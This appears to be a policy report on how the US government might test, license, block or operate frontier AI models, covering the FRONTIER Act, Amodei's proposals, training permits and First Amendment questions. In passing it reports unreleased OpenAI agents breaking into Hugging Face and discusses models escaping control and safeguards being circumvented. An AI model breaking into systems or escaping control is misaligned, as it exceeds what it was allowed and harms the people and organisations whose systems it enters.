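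S. 2938 would have the government test frontier AI models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to the Energy Department before putting them on the market. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has staff cleared for secret work. Publishing a model's weights would count as deployment, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, so the bill would cover open-weight models, which the White House's voluntary framework appears to leave out. Companies that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

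The bill makes participation a condition of release but sets no score that a model has to reach. Congress could create a similar system by making CAISI's voluntary testing agreements compulsory. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, outlines an early draft of the FRONTIER Act that opened with provisions on CAISI. The sponsors' summary of the later bill describes no role for CAISI.

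Compulsory testing would at least stop a company from keeping a model away from the evaluators. But officials who found something alarming would still have to rely on other laws to stop a release, as they did with Fable. The company would know no better than before which results might lead officials to act.

### The FRONTIER Act's private assessors

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

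- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it releases it, and must report serious safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. This tier starts at $1 billion of spending on AI development and $50 million of revenue over three years.
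- A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence. This tier starts at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue.

The annual auditor checks whether a company did what it promised. An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough, and it can see unredacted records at any time. The bill does not require developers to get the IVO's approval before releasing a model.

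Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

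Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a "regulatory market" for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators, who would compete to find the best way to achieve those results. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Private regulators could pay specialists more than a government agency can and change their tests without waiting for new legislation.

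The weak point is that developers choose their own assessors, as software companies choose their testing laboratories. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes another sponsor, Scott Franklin, who expects the bill to cover only a "handful of companies", so an IVO might depend on one or two clients for most of its income. The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be strict, but a dangerous failure may not come to light for years. The bill also requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report to Congress on whether the IVOs remain independent. Congress could reduce the problem further by having the Under Secretary assign the assessors, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors.

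### What counts as safe enough

IVOs would judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or escaping control.

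Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $50 billion of benefits and thinks it has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the true chance is 6%, the expected harm is $60 billion and the model should fail. No current test can reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 6% risk of something that has never happened, so the decision could depend on a guess.

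The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but the patients who benefit are mostly the ones who bear the risks. An AI model's benefits go largely to its users and developer, while the victims of a disaster may never have used it. Aviation regulators avoid this trade-off by setting a maximum probability for each catastrophic failure, however useful the aircraft is.

The thresholds could also become outdated, because the Under Secretary may raise them but not lower them. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, that model could fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

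### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act does include a power to block models, but only in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
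2. A final order needs a written finding that the risk is imminent. It lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

Together, the two orders could stop a model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. Each order must state its reasons and the conditions that would end it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. The June 2026 letter about Fable gave Anthropic none of these protections.

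A company could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order, compared with $1 million for most other violations. A company with $20 billion of annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the smaller fine would be less than 2% of its daily revenue.

No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would make informal pressure harder to justify. But the bill defines "imminent" only as present or impending, so a court might decide that a model with serious but less immediate dangers did not qualify.

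The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws among those they want to override. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, Illinois's audits might never begin.

### A regulator modelled on the FAA

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regulator like the FAA that could block a release without declaring an emergency. Anthropic had previously supported only disclosure laws. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how AI's dangers would appear or how to test for them, so stricter rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough, largely because of what an early Mythos model could do in cyberattacks.

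Under his plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the tests showed an unacceptable risk of any of these. It could not act against a model for other harms, such as spreading political lies or putting people out of work.

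Amodei leaves open whether the tester should be a government agency or a private assessor that the government authorises and inspects. Private assessors would be more independent than the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, as long as the developer could not punish them for reporting a bad result.

He also doesn't say what would happen if the government failed to decide in time. His wording suggests that officials would have to object to stop a release, as under the 1938 drug law. An understaffed regulator would then let models through by default. If companies had to wait for approval instead, the same regulator would delay safe models.

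### Evaluators inside companies and a waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) extended his plan to models still inside a company. He proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can help build better AI, and a requirement that safety keep pace with capabilities. Under the last principle, officials could stop a model's training or use if its capabilities passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

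The evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, much like resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that they would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Unlike nuclear inspectors, they would work for an outside organisation rather than the government.

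Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let such evaluators in. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could entitle evaluators to that access, as nuclear regulations entitle inspectors to enter a plant at once. Mowshowitz also doubts that required risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to get around them.

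The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei wants a company to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a more capable new model to develop the next one. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exception for safety research.

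With a 90-day wait, a chain in which each model helps build the next could advance at most four times a year. A 60-day wait would allow six steps and a 14-day wait 26. Researchers could go on using the old model in the meantime, so the actual delay depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs

w × (1 − 1/s) days.

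A 60-day wait delays research by 30 days if the new model would double the speed of research, and by 54 days if it would make research ten times as fast. The rule would therefore cause little delay when the improvement is small and much more when it is large, which is when people would most need time to study the new model.

### Objections from both sides

Some of Amodei's critics think he would give the state too much power, while others think he would restrain companies too little. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

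Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let the leading firms shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut a model down. The risk to competitors depends on where the threshold is set. The FRONTIER Act would have little effect on a small company that uses someone else's model, but a newcomer whose spending was about to reach $10 billion would face costs that its established rivals could absorb more easily. The complaint about officials is partly unfair, because Amodei had called in June for protection against political favouritism, though he did not explain how it would work.

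Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also worry that a regulator could be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They would first improve the government's ability to understand automated AI research and respond to it. They are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. Their approach keeps options open, but a government that waits for better evidence may lack the legal power to act when that evidence arrives.

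Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The waiting period would still allow four large improvements a year, which could change the technology very quickly.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, make a more basic objection. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one at a time would give companies an official endorsement without making the models safe. If they are right, changing who does the testing would not help much. Tests can still detect some dangers. The British institute, for example, found ways around every set of safeguards it examined. But it is much easier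 to show that a safeguard fails than to show that a model will never do serious harm.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill it has backed was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has since written that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic's response to a bill with those features would be better evidence of its position than another essay.

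### Permits to train

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require permission much earlier. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's permission to develop an advanced model and again to deploy one, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to change a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that companies would have to give the department complete access to their data centres.

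The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and the head of the department would adjust the figure each year. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy those not yet released, until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

This pause has no fixed end, so it would continue if a president who disliked the department left posts empty or Congress refused to fund them. Taken literally, the ban on modifying models would also stop a company from retraining one to fix a dangerous flaw.

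The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this to include systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models on sale in 2026 arguably meet that description. The Standard describes a narrower definition in the House bill, under which a system must surpass humans in most fields or be able to destroy or disempower humanity.

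People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the two lawmakers call the corporate death penalty. Their summary describes no special appeal process, so a company would presumably have to challenge the department's decisions under ordinary administrative law.

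Training permits would cover the period before release, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials could inspect the developer's security and testing plans, but because the model would not exist yet, they would have to estimate its capabilities from those of earlier models. This is harder than licensing a reactor, whose designers can calculate most of its behaviour before they build it.

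Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. However, it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### What the next Congress could pass

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 made AI legislation more likely but did not remove the main obstacle. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects them to hold at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need only four Republicans. Several Republican senators, including Hawley, already want stronger rules.

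President Trump opposes binding regulation and could veto such a bill. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat agreed, that would still require 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as making companies protect their model weights from theft, have a better chance. He suggests attaching AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. A training permit looks very unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or Congress overrides him after a disaster.

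### State ownership and state-run development

Sanders has also proposed that the state own half of the largest AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, and use the income to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports his estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The purpose is to share AI's profits, and companies would still develop the models. But the fund would lose $700 billion if a safety decision cut the value of its shares by 10%, so the government would have a new reason to avoid strict rules.

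Proposals for state operation would put the government in charge of AI development. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have a government project to build AI more capable than people. The leading researchers would move to a secure site, and AI and cloud companies would work with the government much as weapons contractors do. The government would control the most powerful models and the computers that trained them.

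Aschenbrenner's first reason is that a private company cannot protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, which could steal years of work by copying one set of weights. His other main reason is that decisions about such a powerful technology need a clear chain of command and should not rest with a few executives. A single project could also slow down to solve a safety problem without an American rival overtaking it. Hart and colleagues' argument about nuclear weapons also supports state-run development, since a contract cannot foresee every use of a system that could threaten the state.

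Competition with China has led others to a similar idea. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted the government to give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding. The plan was meant to speed up development, so it would not necessarily leave more time for safety.

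Even the security argument is uncertain. A single site is easier to guard than several companies, but also a more valuable target. The Manhattan Project worked under military secrecy, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also warn that such an American project could provoke China into sabotaging it.

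The greater danger is that nobody could restrain whoever controlled the project. Amodei's June essay describes how a government could use AI for mass surveillance, or order automated weapons to do things that human soldiers might refuse to do. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the leading developers would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Aschenbrenner responds to this kind of worry by arguing that elections, courts and the military chain of command restrain a government more than anything restrains a chief executive. His argument is fair when applied to private companies acting alone, but weaker when applied to regulated ones, because neither the company nor the regulator controls everything.

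Competing developers also check each other's work. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic used other companies' models to argue that the danger was limited. Fewer outsiders could do either for a single secret project. Its employees could not easily leave for a more careful competitor, and officials who had promised results might ignore warnings, as the FAA did with the helicopter route near Washington.

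An international project would avoid giving one government all this power. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose that member states run the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI and ban such work everywhere else. But the ban would work only if the United States, China and other countries let outsiders check their data centres, and the Soviet Union rejected a comparable plan for nuclear technology in the 1940s.

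## Should frontier AI be handled in the same way?

In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus told Congress that AI needed something like the FDA. A year later, Carpenter and Ezell listed the conditions that let approval regulation work for medicines and asked whether frontier AI met them. They doubted that it did, but thought new policies or changes in the industry might allow it to. Some of the facts have changed since then.

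### How well frontier AI meets the conditions

A regulator needs something definite to approve. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients. An AI model is less fixed, because a customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change can make it more dangerous, and regulators may then learn little about the version people use from testing the original.

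Lawmakers have mostly relied on computing thresholds, which determine which models the rules cover but not when a changed model needs a new review. Fable and Mythos, for example, share an underlying model but pose different risks. A regulator could approve a particular combination of model, safeguards and permitted users, and review it again if any of them changed substantially. This would work only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers.

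Officials also need to be able to find the firms, and there can't be too many of them. Carpenter and Ezell suspected that approval regulation depends partly on a few companies dominating the industry. Frontier AI largely meets this condition in the United States, where six companies signed the September accord. But many more businesses adapt models and build products on them, and these businesses often know too little about a model to test it well.

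Development is fairly visible, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owner of the data centre would notice. In the EU, developers already have to notify the Commission. But officials may know that a model exists without knowing what it is doing. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug sitting on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas somebody could steal an unreleased model and misuse it. OpenAI's agents have since shown that an unreleased model can also do damage on its own.

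AI tests are much easier to hide than drug trials. A developer can test a model privately ten times and report only the most reassuring result. Government evaluators who run their own tests, as CAISI and the British institute do, partly solve this problem.

Regulators should be wary of promises to test a product after its release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

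The largest gap is in measuring the risk. Officials can't give AI catastrophes a reliable probability, because nobody can count them the way doctors count cases of a known harm, such as liver damage, in a drug trial. Officials may also fail to imagine the catastrophe that happens. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American regulators ran stress tests on the two largest mortgage companies, but the tests did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

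Evaluators have far more experience than they did in 2024, and recent incidents have given them real failures to study. But the tests are still weak. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), a former security chief at Facebook called the available frameworks for evaluating models' security skills "not fantastic".

Carpenter and Ezell considered weak tests and poor enforcement the two greatest obstacles to approval regulation. Enforcement looks more manageable in late 2026, at least against a few large American companies, but the tests have improved less.

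### Arguments for a strong state role

The most basic argument is that a dangerous model could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and its developer may never pay for the damage.

The best objection is that releasing a model increases the risk only to the extent that it lets attackers do more than they already could. Stamos helped organise an open letter arguing that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Anthropic's tests of the technique in Amazon's report also suggested this. Harm to third parties is therefore a strong reason to hold back a model that is clearly ahead of everything else available, but a much weaker one if the model only matches its rivals.

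Governments also have secret threat information that they can't share with every developer. But outsiders can't check a secret test, so if officials misjudge a model, its developer may be unable to show the mistake. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear even which models the White House's unpublished framework covers.

Another argument is that oversight is practical because so few companies build frontier models. An agency might station inspectors at six developers, even if it could never inspect a thousand. But a regulator can become too dependent on a small industry, as the FAA did on Boeing. The number of developers could also grow, because better training methods reduce the computing power needed to build a model of a given ability.

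Finally, companies are under commercial pressure to release models early. Suppose two developers each want another month of testing, but either would lose its biggest customers to the other if it waited alone. Both therefore release immediately. A rule requiring both to wait would solve this problem.

But governments also face competitive pressure, as Trump's hesitation over his June order showed, so a regulator may be reluctant to delay a model when the main rival is another country.

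### Arguments against it

One objection is that models change too quickly for officials to review them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model and the software around it. A yearly or even quarterly review would often be out of date.

They propose that auditors list the conditions under which each finding holds, withdraw it when those conditions change, and monitor models automatically between full reviews. The FAA takes a similar approach to modified aircraft. AI regulators would have to decide in advance which changes need a review, and the 737 MAX shows that a company may present an important change as a minor one.

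Agencies also lack specialists, but they may not need many because there are few frontier models. Stein and colleagues thought AI audits might take hundreds of people, whereas American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. Britain's institute has hired such specialists, so the American shortage is partly a choice.

The objection that nobody has agreed how safe a model must be is harder to answer. Levy and Perl compared the rules in the EU, China and the United States and found that none of the main frameworks gives a number for acceptable risk or a way to check it. They also cite research in which small changes to the format of a question made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A model could therefore pass a safety test and then fail an almost identical one.

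In Levy and Perl's proposed solution, a public authority first sets a maximum probability of failure and the range of conditions it covers. A statistical test then estimates whether the system stays below that limit. They demonstrate this on an automatic braking system. But their method measures random errors and does not address deliberate attacks, so it would not cover a criminal who keeps rewording a request until the model helps.

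Officials can sometimes act without knowing the precise probability of harm, because it is easier to show that a model is dangerous than to prove it safe. For example, if testers with ordinary skills get a model to write a working attack on a power grid, officials can justify a delay on that evidence. But this approach misses any danger the testers fail to find.

Drug regulation also began without good tests, and modern trials developed alongside increasingly strict laws. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could learn by experiment in the same way, but warn that some AI disasters might be so severe that it would be hard to recover and apply the lesson.

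Another objection is that open-weight and foreign models could escape the rules. Chinese companies have become the default source of open-weight models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Strict American rules could drive more customers to them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

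Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that rules matter most for the most capable models, and that Chinese models are not among them. If he is right, holding back an American model gives people time to fix software flaws only until a comparable foreign model arrives. Officials therefore need to measure regularly how far foreign models are behind American ones.

Strict rules in one country don't always lead others to undercut it. Carpenter and Ezell note that European countries once had looser drug rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard.

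American open-weight models are a separate problem because the government can control their release but not what happens afterwards. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can exempt these models in all circumstances and also deal with catastrophic risks. As a compromise, the Manhattan Institute suggests protecting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would regularly publish capable open-weight models that had passed an independent risk evaluation.

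Approval before release also comes too late to prevent harm inside the company, which is a reason to supervise companies earlier rather than leave them alone. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that both the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that independent auditors can check. Inspectors inside the companies could do some of this checking, but as the corrosion at Davis-Besse showed, they also have to look in the right places.

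Critics also fear that regulation will protect the largest companies from competition. *Freedom First*, by the libertarian group The Advocates, warns that firms with big legal teams and contacts inside agencies will shape the rules until those rules "become a moat". It proposes relying on existing laws instead, such as those against fraud and discrimination. Those laws can punish a company that deceives its customers but do little to stop a foreign hacker.

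A high threshold would spare most small companies, and informal control can favour insiders even more than a written law does. In spring 2026 the White House refused to let Anthropic give an early Mythos model to more companies, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz agrees with the technology policy expert Neil Chilson that such arbitrary decisions can be worse than formal regulation. Mowshowitz thinks a formal approval process, limited to the leading companies' biggest models, could be good and may already be necessary.

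### The danger of political abuse

An official who can block a model could also use that power to punish a critic. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the US government moved to put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in a court brief that the Pentagon was punishing an uncooperative company.

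Some people suspected the same motive when the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, denied this and said the restrictions were meant to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon".

The main reply is that officials already have much of this power. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump has taken control of AI releases without explicit authority from Congress. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would restrain officials more than the informal system does, but it would also give every future administration the power to block models.

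Congress could limit the grounds for blocking a model to a few severe dangers, as Amodei proposes. Officials should also not interfere with the documents in which developers set out a model's values. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that the First Amendment, which forbids the US government to abridge freedom of speech, is an obstacle to regulating what these documents say.

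### Is releasing a model protected speech?

The First Amendment could also affect an approval law that has nothing to do with politics. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking or publishing before they do it. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring permission first could be a prior restraint. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this.

The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the US government classified strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, wanted to publish an encryption program online, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. A federal judge ruled that his code was speech. In 1999 an appeals panel also found the restrictions unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Regulators then loosened the rules, and the case ended without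 a final appellate ruling, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*.

The lawsuit over Fable could also end without resolving much, because the Commerce Department lifted the controls within weeks, leaving the court less reason to rule.

In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, the legal scholars Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue that a model's weights are almost never speech, because no human writes them or can read them. They don't think a model's answers are generally human speech either, because a model can produce countless statements that neither its developer nor its user has thought of or agrees with. But they accept that people use models as tools for expression, which gives the models some weaker First Amendment protection.

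Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He argues that people choose the texts that go into a language model as an editor chooses texts for an anthology, and that the Supreme Court protects that kind of choice. He also doubts that it matters whether humans can read the weights, since the law can protect the speech encoded on a CD even though nobody can read the marks without a machine.

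Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a middle position. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other, and text that people create with a model's help, but not the model's weights. This seems the most plausible reading of the encryption cases, but it is still a prediction.

### What kind of approval could survive in court

If courts decide that an AI law restricts speech, whether they uphold it will depend partly on what it targets. A law aimed at particular ideas or subjects faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A law that affects speech only incidentally faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy.

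The Supreme Court used this easier test in the case of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War. It upheld his conviction because the government was punishing him for destroying the card, not for his opinion. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, from the free-speech group FIRE, applies this reasoning to AI systems that both talk and act. A rule against agents breaking into computers would be much easier to defend than one against models criticising the president.

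Tests for weapons information are harder to classify because they assess what a model writes. Mark and Scher think a narrow rule could survive even strict scrutiny. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, even without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. A similar argument could justify keeping people from getting a model's help with biological weapons. But a judge might find the danger of losing control of AI too speculative.

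The procedure matters as well. Mark and Scher explain that a licensing system that restricts speech normally needs four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- prompt decisions
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licence for model weights, whether or not the weights turn out to be speech. This favours a law that requires officials to show that a model is dangerous over one that requires its developer to prove that it is safe. If a court treated the White House's framework as a licence, its secret standards and lack of a right of appeal would make it hard to defend.

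The government would find it much harder to stop people from publishing AI research, because it would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

Even a milder law could be challenged in court. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment.

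A president probably can't create a general licensing system alone. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher therefore think approval regulation would require a new law. They also worry that the normal process for writing federal regulations is too slow for AI, so Congress might have to set some deadlines and procedures itself.

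### Testing, blocking and operating

People who argue about government control of AI often conflate three questions: whether the state should test models, whether it should be able to block their release, and whether it should operate them. A good argument for giving the state one of these roles may offer little support for the others, as the table shows.

| Argument | Supports state testing? | Supports a power to block? | Supports state operation? |
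|---|---|---|---|
| People outside the company bear the risk | Yes, if the company's evidence is unreliable | Yes | Only if rules and inspections can't control the risk |
| Officials have secret information about threats | Yes | Not by itself | No |
| Companies compete to release models first | Partly: an outside warning is harder to ignore | Yes | Partly: a single project would have no domestic rival |
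| Foreign spies could steal a model | No | No | Partly, but the state could require better security instead |
| The work needs a single coordinator | No | No | Yes, for the coordination itself |

Governments often have one of these powers without the others. The British government tests AI models but can't block them, while the FDA can block a drug without running the trials itself.

State testing is the easiest of the three to justify. It can find weaknesses a company missed, and the company remains free to release the model if it disagrees with the findings. A power to block releases needs a stronger justification, because a mistake could keep a useful product from millions of people. It also needs a legal process, which an advisory test does not.

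Opponents of licensing may still worry that testing will lead to it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observes that the June order disclaimed mandatory licensing but created the kind of benchmark a mandatory system would need. That makes a later licensing law easier to write, but Congress would still have to decide that blocking models was worth the drawbacks.

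State operation needs a separate argument. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI because they have absorbed powerful technologies before, such as tanks and missiles. He wants security measures that distribute some of the power instead of only concentrating it. His examples don't show that the state must develop AI itself, since private companies build many of the tanks and missiles that armies use.

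Air traffic control is mainly relevant to this third question, because each block of airspace needs a single operator. AI models generally don't need to share a single operator, since OpenAI can delay a model without knowing what Anthropic plans to do, and a regulator can review each company's model separately.

Some AI safety work might need a coordinator, for example to give the makers of important software early access to several companies' models. A government could do this without running the models itself, just as the FAA's command centre can delay a flight without operating the airline.

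*We Know What It Looks Like*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses air traffic control to contrast AI companies with American aviation, which handles more than 44,000 flights a day with about one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours. One of its examples is a long investigation that traced an engine failure to a crack in a single fan blade. This is a good argument for understanding a system thoroughly and studying its failures. But private companies made that engine and flew the aircraft, so the example doesn't show that the government should operate AI.
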